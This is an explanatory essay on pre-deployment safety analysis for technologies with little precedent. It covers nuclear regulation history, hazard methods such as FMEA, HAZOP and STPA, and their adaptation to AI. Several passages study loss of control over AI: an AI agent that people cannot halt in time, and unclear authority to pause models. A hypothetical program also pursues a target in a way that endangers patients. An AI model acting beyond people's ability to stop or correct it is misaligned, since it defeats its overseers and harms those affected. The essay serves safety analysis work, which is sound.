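# Pre-deployment safety analysis for technologies with little precedent

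## What is pre-deployment safety analysis, and why is it hard without precedent?

Pre-deployment safety analysis is the structured study of how a technology could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and what would prevent it, carried out before the technology is used. Engineers do a version of this for bridges and aircraft using a long record of earlier failures. But nuclear reactors had no such record in the 1950s, certain experiments in biology and particle physics have lacked one since, and the most capable AI systems lack one now.

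Nuclear reactors are an early and well-documented case. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting the industry and protecting the public from it. The AEC had to approve or reject utilities' applications to build plants. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) lists some of the questions that nobody could yet answer for its reviewers: how radiation changes a reactor's materials, how long steel lasts under stress in a reactor, how water reacts with uranium and other elements there, and what would limit people's exposure after a large accident. Because several designs were competing and there were no general standards, the staff judged each application individually.

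Accident statistics could not determine whether a reactor's risk was acceptable. In *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors* (1955), McCullough, Mills and Teller wrote that there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences, so deciding on an acceptable risk took a certain amount of judgement. They attributed the clean record partly to luck, called reactors deceptively safe, and wanted operators to be as careful after ten years of safe running as on the first day. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the AEC's oversight committee in Congress in 1956 that finding the hazard acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

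That was candid, but it leaves open what makes a judgement competent when no one has seen the system fail. Most methods that analysts have developed since are meant to make that judgement more rigorous, or to replace part of it with something more reliable.

### Hazard, risk and the moment of deployment

A hazard is a state or property of a system that can lead to harm under bad conditions. McCullough and colleagues estimated that a reactor producing 60,000 kilowatts of electricity still holds, a day after shutdown, as much radioactivity as 300 tons of radium. That radioactive material is a hazard even if none of it escapes. Harm is the death, injury or damage that follows if it does. Risk is the possible harms of an activity, together with how likely and how severe each is. Two identical reactors present the same hazard, but the one near a city carries the larger risk. In 1956, McCullough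 used "hazard" to mean something closer to what analysts now call risk. A gate is a point in development that a project may not pass until it meets a stated condition.

"Deployment" is harder to define, because the point when a technology first becomes able to do the harm in question differs from field to field. For a reactor, it is first operation. The AEC would let a company start building while some safety questions were still open, but required it to apply for a licence before loading fuel and starting up.

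An experiment is deployed the first time it is performed. There may be no product or customers, and the danger lies in running the experiment at all. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on how societies have managed new technologies, describes three lines of research in which the experiments themselves raised fears of catastrophe. In the early 1970s biologists began to splice DNA from different organisms, virologists later tried to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, and physicists built accelerators to smash heavy nuclei together at new energies.

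An AI model can go through at least three kinds of deployment. Its developer first uses it inside the company, for instance to write code. The developer may then offer it to the public through an app or a programming interface. Some developers also let anyone download the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Internal use exposes the company's own systems to a model that few people have examined. Public access adds many users, some of them malicious, though the company can still watch for misuse and withdraw the service. The company cannot recall downloaded weights, and people who have a copy can try to remove the model's safeguards. An analysis that supports internal use therefore does not automatically support public access or the release of weights.

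Analysts also have to decide what exactly is being deployed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) focuses on AI systems, meaning the model together with its tools and interfaces, rather than on the stand-alone model. On that view, an old model connected to a powerful new tool may need a new analysis even though the model has not changed.

### Three kinds of missing knowledge

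People who say that a technology lacks precedent may mean that it has produced too few accidents for useful statistics, that it may fail in ways nobody has thought of, or that nobody agrees which other cases resemble it. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others.

The first difficulty is that there are too few events to establish how rare accidents are. During the reactor debates of the late 1960s, the AEC's staff settled on an informal goal of no more than one major accident per million years of reactor operation. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−rT). At a rate of one per million reactor-years, that chance falls to 0.05 after about three million reactor-years, so an analyst would need an accident-free record of that length to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below the goal. A fleet of 1,000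 reactors would take 3,000 years to accumulate it. A decade or two of safe running is consistent with the goal, but also with accident rates thousands of times higher.

Estimates made without the record were no better. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts from the mid-1960s. One contractor, working from sparse operating data, could set only a loose upper limit of one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation. A second estimate, which combined judgement with data on component failures, put the probability somewhere between one in a hundred million and one in ten million billion per reactor-year. The first figure is twenty trillion times the lowest figure in the second estimate. Regulatory staff found such numbers useless, and the AEC did not publish them.

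Analysts may also not know all the ways a technology can fail. Until 1966, nuclear safety reviewers counted on the containment building, the heavy shell around a reactor, to hold in whatever an accident released. That year, experts examining plans for two large plants, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, recognised that a molten core in a reactor that large might melt through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment. This scenario became known as the "China syndrome". Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that even the worst accident had been assumed to have no consequences for the public. More accurate failure rates for pumps and valves would not have exposed the mistake, because earlier analyses had left out this accident and so gave it no probability.

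The third gap is the lack of an agreed comparison. Analysts can sometimes estimate a new technology's risk from the record of similar technologies, provided that experts agree on which ones are similar. They did not agree about the accelerators at Brookhaven, on Long Island, and at CERN, near Geneva. A few physicists thought that collisions of heavy nuclei there might conceivably set off a process that destroyed the Earth. Such a machine could be grouped with the many earlier accelerators that have harmed nobody outside the laboratory, or treated as the first of a new class, because it was built to create conditions that earlier machines could not. The starting estimate depends heavily on this choice, and the new machine has no data of its own to settle it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, analogies with better-known processes yielded at best very weak upper limits on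 the probability of catastrophe, both for the accelerators and for the feared biological experiments.

AI developers face all of these gaps together. Jackson and colleagues contrast frontier AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where analysts can specify and bound the ways a system can fail. The contrast is fair for today's reactors, but it overstates how well engineers could bound failures in early ones. Engineers gained some of that ability through experience, and in 1965 they wrongly thought they had already bounded the problem.

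Some of the difference looks harder to remove, though. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an analyst can break a power grid into transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but cannot do the same with a neural network. Retraining also changes the network's behaviour. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. They propose estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and recording the assumptions behind each estimate. This seems sensible when there are few past events to draw on, since it avoids claiming precision that nobody has. It helps much less with a hazard that no one has listed, for which they recommend leaving a generous margin.

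### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting to see a technology's effects makes the technology harder to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, made this argument in 1980, and Genus and Stirling quote it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". A technology's effects show up as it spreads, but by then companies have invested in it and customers have arranged their lives around it, so both have reasons to resist change. Pre-deployment analysis is an attempt to learn about some of these effects early, while the technology is still easy to change.

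*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of experience, which suggests that the dilemma is less severe than its starkest versions imply. A new industrial process may emit a known pollutant, and chemists can still predict what that pollutant will do. In nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge was poorer, but control was unusually strong because competent organisations ran a limited number of plants or highly standardised aircraft, with several layers of safeguards. The worst trouble came from newly discovered mechanisms of harm. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, were already in large-scale use when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in the 1970s that chlorine from them destroys the ozone layer. The novelty that matters most for safety is therefore in how a technology causes harm, and even a very new technology may cause harm in mostly familiar ways.

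According to the same article, regulators often let a harmful activity grow and then catch up with it, as they did with car exhaust, but this counts as success only if nature does not collapse in the meantime. Learning by accident works when the people who suffer the first failure, or their successors, can repair the damage and use the lesson. If the harm is irreversible, the lesson comes too late to help. An engineered virus that spreads between people does not stop spreading when the experiment ends, and if an accelerator had destroyed the planet, nobody would have been left to redesign it. Reactor accidents fall in between. Regulators do learn from them, but the 1986 Chernobyl accident caused roughly 35 early deaths and was projected to cause 4,000 later ones from cancer.

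Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose errors people can correct. Genus and Stirling collect several strategies from his work, including keeping several technical options open and making performance less sensitive to mistakes. They add that a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than a few huge ones. This is good advice for deciding how to deploy a technology. For example, it favours a limited trial of an AI model over an immediate release of its weights. But it relies on the harm ending, or at least slowing, once people change course. Where the harm would continue anyway, safety depends mostly on the analysis done beforehand.

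A good outcome does not prove that the analysis was sound. The DNA-splicing experiments and the accelerators went ahead after expert review, and no catastrophe followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says this may have been either responsible risk management or a lucky gamble. If the reviewers had estimated the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion when it was really one in a hundred, the most likely result would still have been no catastrophe.

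### Four tasks

Pre-deployment safety analysis has four tasks: finding the hazards, judging how likely and how severe the resulting harms are, comparing the result with what is acceptable, and acting on the comparison. These tasks are worth distinguishing because an analysis can succeed at one and fail at the next.

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for Congress that a very bad reactor accident might cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had only a poll of experts to indicate how likely such an accident was. The experts thought the likelihood was exceedingly low, and the AEC conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Opponents of nuclear power could now quote the estimated damage, and the AEC could not respond with a defensible probability.

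Regulators can approve a technology even after their advisers report that they know too little to call it safe. In 1956 a consortium of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was much more complex than the ones engineers knew. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) quotes the advisory committee's internal finding that there was "insufficient information" to give assurance that the plant could run there without public hazard. The finding did not bind the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was also responsible for promoting the industry, and it granted the construction permit anyway.

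To find hazards, analysts need systematic search methods and scenarios that trace a sequence of events from a starting cause to a harm. Reactor regulators based their early reviews on one kind of scenario, the design basis accident, which a plant has to withstand. Tests and deliberate attacks on the finished system can reveal hazards that nobody imagined and show how easily a known hazard leads to harm. To estimate likelihood, analysts use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into smaller events and combines their probabilities. Where data run out, they use structured questioning of specialists. Both methods can produce extremely small probabilities, and it is reasonable to question how far to trust them.

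Deciding how much risk is acceptable is only partly a technical matter. McCullough and colleagues observed that people who work at a reactor knowingly accept its dangers but the neighbours do not, and concluded that operators owed the neighbours a stricter duty. A regulator or company can set a risk threshold in advance, above which the activity may not go ahead, and require a reasoned argument that the evidence puts the system below it.

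Acting on the result requires someone with the power to stop the project. Nuclear regulators have that power through licensing. In pathogen research, it lies largely with funders and review bodies, and in AI, much of it still lies with the companies that build the models. Lawmakers have begun to ask AI developers for analysis, but Jackson and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, largely leave the methods of risk assessment undefined, so two developers could both report assessing a model's risks after doing quite different things.

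## How do analysts find the ways a new system could cause harm?

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. It comes before any estimate of probability, because analysts cannot estimate the probability of an accident they have not identified. Engineers have several established methods for this search, which differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

A hypothetical hospital ward illustrates the differences. Some patients there need insulin, a hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too much can cause seizures, coma or death, and too little leaves blood sugar dangerously high. A nurse measures a patient's blood sugar with a meter, which sends the reading to an electronic record. An AI program uses the record to propose a dose. The nurse confirms or rejects the proposal, injects the insulin and enters the dose in the record.

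### FMEA: starting from the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from a system's components. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes five steps. Analysts divide the system into components and write down what each one is for. They list the ways each component could fail to do this, with the causes and effects. They then score the failures and choose countermeasures.

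One component on the ward is the meter that measures blood sugar. It could read too high, perhaps because of a contaminated test strip. The analysts trace the effect of this failure upward through the system. The record would hold a wrong number, the program would propose too much insulin, and the patient's blood sugar would drop too far. The analysts then do the same for the record, the program and the screen.

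To score a failure, Sulaman and colleagues rate its severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 125. The detectability rating is usually higher for faults that are harder to detect. If the false reading scores 5 for severity, 2 for probability and 4 for difficulty of detection, its number is 40. This helps a team decide what to fix first, but it is unreliable for a new technology because the probability rating is mostly a guess. Multiplying can also rank a rare catastrophe (5 × 1 × 4 = 20) below a common nuisance (2 × 5 × 3 = 30).

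FMEA is good at finding what happens when a part breaks. It is weaker on combinations of failures, since analysts consider one cause at a time. A fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back through combinations of failures, fills some of that gap. FMEA is also harder to apply to software, which, as Sulaman and colleagues note, often behaves incorrectly without failing in the traditional sense. Engineers can list incorrect behaviour as a failure mode only if they know what the correct behaviour would have been.

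### HAZOP: starting from the intended design

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a standard method in the chemical industry, a team looks for departures from what the designers intended. The team takes one section of the design at a time, states what should happen there, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a cooling pipe, the team might combine "reverse" with "flow", then work out what could send coolant backwards, what would follow, and what would stop it. Sulaman and colleagues describe a typical team as five or six analysts from different disciplines, with a leader.

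On the ward, "no dose", "more dose" and "less dose" all lead to sensible questions. The team might interpret "reverse dose", which looks meaningless at first, as the program proposing insulin for a patient who needs sugar. Many teams also use words about time, such as "early" and "late", which matter here.

The guide words are useful because they make people spend a few minutes on possibilities they would otherwise dismiss. But the team needs a clear description of what the system is meant to do, so that they can compare those possibilities against it. This is easy to write for a pipe but mostly unavailable for a general-purpose chatbot, which people use for tasks as different as answering tax questions and writing poetry.

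### STPA: starting from control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleague John Thomas wrote the *STPA Handbook* (2018), the main guide to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA is a four-stage method that treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, meaning any person, team or program that directs something else, can cause an accident by giving a dangerous instruction even when every part is working.

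The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. On the ward, the loss is injury to a patient. One hazard is that a patient has more insulin acting in the body than they need, and another is that they have too little. Analysts describe hazards as states of the whole system, without mentioning causes. Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "a patient must never have more insulin acting in the body than they need."

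In the second stage, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs what and what information comes back. The nurse controls the patient's treatment by giving or withholding insulin. The program influences the nurse by proposing doses, and hospital managers set the rules for both. Information returns through the meter and the record. Each controller also relies on a model of what it controls, which is a belief about the patient's condition for the nurse and stored data for the program. When the model is wrong, even a good decision rule can produce a dangerous instruction.

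The third stage is the most mechanical. The analysts take each instruction, or "control action", and look for four types of unsafe control action. For the action "nurse gives insulin", they might write:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example on the ward |
|---|---|
| A controller does not provide a necessary action | The nurse gives no insulin when blood sugar is dangerously high |
| A controller provides an action that is unsafe in the circumstances | The nurse gives a full dose while an earlier dose is still acting |
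| A controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse gives mealtime insulin long before the meal arrives |
| A controller stops an action too soon or continues it too long | The nurse leaves an insulin drip running after blood sugar has fallen |

An injection is over in seconds, so the last row applies only to patients on a drip.

In the fourth stage, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about and write these explanations as loss scenarios. In a 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, Falzone and Treynor Sloss of Google look for causes in the controller's behaviour, the feedback it receives, the route its instruction takes, and the thing it controls. In the second row of the table, for example, the nurse might have the right information and misjudge it, perhaps because the program's explanation was persuasive. Or the information might be missing,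 as in the following case.

At noon a patient's blood sugar is high. The program proposes a dose of insulin and the nurse injects it. Hospital policy allows an hour to record doses, and the nurse has not yet recorded this one when a second nurse, covering the lunch break, measures the patient again at half past twelve. Blood sugar is still high because insulin takes time to work. The record contains a high reading and no recent dose, so the program proposes the full dose again. The second nurse checks the record, finds that it agrees with the proposal, and gives the injection. An hour or two later the patient has twice the intended insulin in the body.

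The danger came from combining a reasonable rule about paperwork with a program that depended on up-to-date paperwork, even though no part failed. The meter was accurate, and the program calculated the right dose for the data it had. The first nurse was within the deadline, and the second made the required check.

FMEA would probably have missed this, because the analysts would have been looking for components that failed at their jobs, and none had. A good team might have listed "dose missing from the record" as a failure mode and traced it upward to the double injection, but only if they treated a delay that policy allowed as a failure. HAZOP would have been more likely to find the problem if the team had applied "late" to the record entry. STPA leads there fairly directly, because at the fourth stage the analysts have to ask how the program's data about the patient could be out of date.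 A simple remedy is that the program should propose nothing until a nurse has confirmed whether the patient has had insulin since the last entry.

Software can contribute to an accident even when it does what its designers specified. Thomas (2017), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, describes an Airbus A320 that ran off a runway and caught fire. Its thrust reversers redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft on the ground, and its software blocked them in the air, where they would be dangerous. The software checked the weight on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels to determine whether the plane had landed. The landing was unusual, and the reversers did not deploy until nine seconds after touchdown. The software was working as specified, and the pilots could not override it.

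### Do the methods find different hazards?

Examples chosen to illustrate STPA naturally favor it. Applying two methods to the same system is a fairer test. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA produced 22, for a combined total of 30 distinct hazards. The researchers count 13 as common to both lists, but two of STPA's broader entries each cover two FMEA entries. Their matching table shows 8 hazards found only with FMEA and 11 found only with STPA.

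STPA gave more detail about causes, especially delayed or corrupted signals between components. The researchers attributed this to its prompts about actions that are missing, wrong or late. Two of the hazards that only STPA found (18 per cent) involved interactions between components, and none of those that only FMEA found did. One would expect this difference, but it is only two hazards, and the researchers concluded that the methods gave similar results overall. Neither list included any human error. The researchers suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but it begins by warning a driver, so this may be a gap in both analyses.

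This was a single small study, and different analysts might have reversed some of the results. But it suggests that STPA does not make FMEA obsolete, since a team that used only STPA would have missed 8 of the 30 hazards. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for the Finnish research centre VTT in 2014, reported very positive experience with STPA, which found faults that traditional analyses had missed. That is good evidence for adding STPA to the older methods, but weaker evidence for replacing them.

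The USENIX article by Falzone and Treynor Sloss reports that Google's teams have found hundreds of loss scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, and that each analysis took weeks of engineering time.

Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes an outage from 2021. One Google program automatically reduces the computing resources reserved for services that seem not to need them. It received a usage figure that was too low for an important service and scheduled a large cut. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified nobody, and the service failed when the cut took effect. Engineers had put much more effort into the program's calculations than into the information it received. Holthaus writes that teams at Google often discover missing or inadequate feedback when they first try STPA.

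STPA is most attractive when there is only a design to study, as is often the case before deployment. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, describe a planned program for showing road closures on Google Maps. It would compare each new list of closures with the previous one and send only the differences to the map. If an update failed to arrive, the next comparison would show no difference, and the program would never resend it. Drivers could then follow the map into a closed street. The analysis took 26 engineer-hours, and the team estimated that fixing the flaw after launch would have taken months. Klein and colleagues say that no component failed, but the problem arises only if an update is lost, so FMEA might well have caught it too.

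These results come from people who use and promote STPA inside Google, and they do not say how many of the flaws an equally long design review would have found. They do acknowledge difficulties. Holthaus reports that about half the people who registered for a three-day workshop attended, and that most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. Drawing a control structure at the right level of detail was especially hard to teach.

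Google has also loosened the method. In Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, a podcast from its reliability engineers, Snover says that the MIT approach expects designers to deal with every scenario, as they would for a nuclear plant. Google's engineers give a lot of weight to the cost of each fix. This is reasonable for a map, but with a technology that could do irreversible harm, a hazard that the analysis identified can still be there at launch.

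### Adapting the search to AI

Unlike the program on the ward, a general-purpose AI model has no fixed job, and engineers cannot divide it into parts with separate functions. Its harms also depend on who uses it and how. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that analysts who study only the components of an AI system overlook the people who develop, deploy and use it, and so miss harms that nobody could predict from the model's parameters. Researchers have tried to deal with this in two ways. One gives analysts a new set of places to look for harms, and the other applies STPA to the organisation around the model.

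Wisakanto and colleagues take the first approach, which they call aspect-oriented hazard analysis. Assessors examine an AI system under four headings. Capabilities are what it can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it has information about, such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings through which it can act. Impact domains are what would be harmed, whether individuals, society or the biosphere. The taxonomy has five levels, running from these headings through groups, aspects and clusters to individual hazards. The hazards listed are only examples, and assessors have to add their own for the system they are assessing.

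They then use three techniques. In bottleneck analysis, assessors imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level, hold the others fixed, and look for harms that become possible. On the ward, they might imagine that the program could operate an insulin pump directly. A wrong dose could then reach a patient without a nurse's check, even if the program's medical knowledge stayed the same. The new risk comes from a change of affordance, so a test of the program's medical knowledge would not reveal it.

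In competence–incompetence analysis, assessors separate harms that come from failing at a task from harms that come from succeeding at it. The program might cause the first kind by confusing two units of measurement. It might cause the second if managers tell it to lower the ward's average blood sugar and it does so by keeping every patient's level close to dangerously low. Wisakanto and colleagues expect harms from competence to be larger and harder to predict, because ordinary tests measure how often a system gets things wrong. FMEA can miss these harms for a similar reason. Finally, in aspect interaction analysis, assessors look for combinations that could cause harm, such as detailed knowledge of a subject together with access to tools that can act on it.

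The taxonomy is deliberately broad rather than deep, on the grounds that a rough answer about an important hazard is worth more than a precise answer about a minor one. This seems right for a first pass over an unfamiliar system. The drawback is that the headings are very general. "Societal impact," for example, reminds an assessor to think about society but gives little guidance on what to consider. The best way to find out whether the taxonomy leads people to hazards they would otherwise have missed would be a side-by-side comparison like the one on the car.

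The second line of work uses STPA to study loss of control, the possibility that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) chose STPA because it already treats every accident as a loss of control in the engineering sense. They give prompts about AI for each part of the control loop: the controller's decision rule, its model of the situation, the thing it controls, and the sensors and delays in between. They try the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

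They acknowledge that their scope is narrow. They cover a simple control loop in normal operation and leave out groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training, and arrangements in which nobody is clearly in charge. Some of the most worrying scenarios involve these omitted cases. They also leave open whether the framework would apply to AI much more capable than people.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models an organisation, a generic AI developer that uses an AI agent to write its own code, and reconstructs its safeguards from public documents. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. One of the eight hazards it lists is that a company's safeguards do not match what its current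 model can do. In one scenario, the safety team orders the agent to stop, but too late. As with the late dose record, this can happen without anything being broken, if the internal decision procedure is slow or the warning is delayed on its way to the team.

Carlucci and colleagues also used STECA, a related method for analysing a description of how an organisation is supposed to work. They applied it to material published by companies and lawmakers and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the documents mention a power to pause or restrict a model without identifying who holds it. They identify someone who can temporarily widen a deployment before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to narrow one. Carlucci and colleagues note that such people may exist inside the companies. But outsiders cannot check, and if no particular person has the power to stop a model, nobody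 may stop it in time.

Analysts use a third method, FRAM, to find ways that ordinary work can weaken safeguards. For example, over several months, staff might grant exceptions to access rules, relax alerts that rarely find anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each decision is sensible, but they all reduce the margin of safety. A model upgrade can have the same effect at once if the safeguards were tuned to the old model. An analysis that was accurate at launch can therefore go out of date even if everyone follows the rules.

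The paper does not confirm that any of these candidate hazards occur at a real company, and it leaves them unranked for that reason. I think at least one of them probably does occur, but that is a judgement about organisations in general.

 The delays and unowned duties they describe are familiar from other industries, so a developer would have good reason to check for them.

Carlucci and colleagues set aside FMEA because it deals with individual components, and HAZOP because it needs a clear design intention. These reasons are fair for the model itself, but the servers, logs and access controls around it have defined functions and can fail, and the study of the car suggests that FMEA would add something to the analysis of those parts. HAZOP may be adaptable too. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which extends STPA to systems that learn, mentions another team that gave HAZOP a hierarchical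 structure so that it could be applied to such systems.

### Can a list of hazards be complete?

The main objection to all these methods is that none of them can show that its list of hazards is complete. To check for omissions, an analyst would need the full set of hazards, and anyone who had that would not need the analysis. Before 1966, for example, reactor reviewers could not tell from their own list that it omitted a molten core breaching the containment.

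STPA's table of unsafe actions is complete only relative to the diagram of the control structure, though the method's supporters sometimes suggest more. Klein and colleagues, for example, describe its output as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss. They are partly right. An action can be missing, unsafe, badly timed or of the wrong duration, and it is difficult to think of a fifth possibility, so analysts who work through every action in the diagram will have considered every type of unsafe action for each. But if a relative brings in a patient's own insulin from home, and the diagram shows only nurses giving insulin, analysts will not find the danger at the third stage, however careful they are. The fourth stage also has no natural end, since there is always another possible reason for a record to be late.

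Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and identify different hazards. They used language models to suggest scenarios, and warn that this can skew which ones people consider. They call their results exploratory rather than exhaustive.

Comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same arithmetic can be applied to the car's hazards. If FMEA entries that match the same STPA hazard are counted as one, FMEA found 19 hazards, STPA found 22, and 11 were on both lists. FMEA therefore found half of the hazards that STPA found. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is about 19 × 22 / 11 = 38. The two methods together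 found 30, so about 8 would remain unknown.

This calculation assumes that the searches were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Hazards that are obvious to one team tend to be obvious to the next, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Two teams of reactor experts in 1965 could have produced long, closely matching lists that both left out the molten core. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that few hazards are missing, though a small one is still a useful sign that many are.

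Leveson argues that analysts should not try to prove they have found every hazard. *Safe by design?* (2020), a Surfing Complexity blog post about one of her talks, reports that she is sceptical of evaluating a system's safety after the design is finished and would rather use the analysis early, to generate requirements that make the design safer. On this view an incomplete list of hazards is still useful, because engineers can remove each hazard on it. This approach suits designers, but it helps regulators less, because they have to approve or reject the finished system and need some idea of what the designers missed.

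Wisakanto and colleagues concede that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so they aim for a structured sample. A reviewer can look at its headings and notice that one is nearly empty, whereas an unstructured list of worries gives a reviewer much less to criticise. But reviewers learn little from the sample about hazards that fit none of its headings, and Jackson and colleagues describe AI risks so varied that existing catalogues contain many overlapping entries.

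A more promising reply is that engineers can sometimes guard against a hazard without knowing all its causes, though they still need a good list of hazards. On the ward, the hazard was too much insulin acting in the patient. A separate monitor that sounds an alarm when blood sugar falls quickly would help with the late record, the contaminated test strip and the insulin from home, whether or not anyone had listed them as causes. The 2021 outage was similar. According to the USENIX article, the system was in a hazardous state for weeks, and anyone who had noticed could have prevented the loss.

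This works when people can detect the hazardous state and have time to act on it. Blood sugar, for example, is easy to measure, and a nurse can give sugar within minutes. AI systems are often harder to monitor. Jackson and colleagues point out that language models can fail in ways that hide the error in their output, so an alarm may have nothing obvious to detect. When harm is fast or irreversible, detection may come too late to help much, so a cause missing from the analysis matters much more.

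## What can scenarios show about a technology nobody has used?

Analysts write scenarios to explain how hazards would lead to harm, which a list of hazards does not do. Nobody can check a scenario about an unused technology against experience, so its intended use matters.

Engineers use bounding scenarios to decide how strong a design must be. They choose the worst event they consider credible and build the system to survive it, assuming it will then survive anything milder.

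Planners use exploratory scenarios, which describe several futures, to prepare for more than the one they expect. Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, made the practice famous around 1960 by working through ways a nuclear war might start, escalate and end. At the oil company Shell, Pierre Wack's planning team asked managers in the early 1970s to consider a future in which oil producers restricted supply and prices jumped, as happened in 1973. Shell's success is often cited in support of the method but is weak evidence for it, because a team that describes several futures has a fair chance of including one that resembles what happens, and companies whose scenarios turned out wrong have little reason to publicise them.

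Causal scenarios trace the path from a hazard to a harm step by step. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) build them for AI-assisted cyberattacks and later give each step a number. They find the steps useful even without numbers, because an analyst can see which step a safeguard would have to block.

People sometimes mistake one use of a scenario for another. For instance, Brookhaven's 1957 estimate of reactor deaths came from a bounding scenario, but readers could easily take it for a forecast.

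### The design basis accident

The design basis accident was a bounding scenario, the worst thing that early regulators thought might realistically happen to a reactor. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the main danger was losing the water that cools it. The regulators assumed that the largest pipe in the cooling system broke completely in two. They also assumed a power cut and the failure of the most important single active component, such as a pump or generator. The designer had to show by calculation that backup pumps would flood the core in time, that the containment would withstand the burst of steam, and that people at the edge of the site would receive less than a set dose of radiation. Regulators eventually added more than a dozen other design basis accidents, but the large pipe break remained the hardest to design for.

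The method let a reviewer check a design without knowing the accident's probability. The spare pumps and thick containment also helped in accidents that nobody had analysed. Its weakness was the assumption that a plant that could survive the largest break could also survive a small one.

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw a high water level in one tank, concluded that the system was too full, and reduced the flow. About half the core melted,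 although the containment kept in most of the radioactivity.

At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps could have replaced the lost water if the operators had left them running. The designers had checked that the equipment could cope with a failed component, but they had not checked what operators would do during a slow leak with misleading instruments. A small leak differs from a large break in more than severity, because it gives operators hours to help or make things worse, while a large break develops so fast that automatic systems have to deal with it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident made much the same point.

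In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

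### Mirror life: a scenario with no prototype

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves, a property called chirality. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. None exists, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that one could be created in 10 to 30 years.

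*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how opinion on mirror bacteria changed. In 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. The group included no immunologist or infectious disease specialist. In 2022 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, took his worries about mirror life to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, who asked ecologists and immunologists to find the flaw in the argument. They could not find one. A larger group then treated the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence as a hypothesis and asked experts to refute it.

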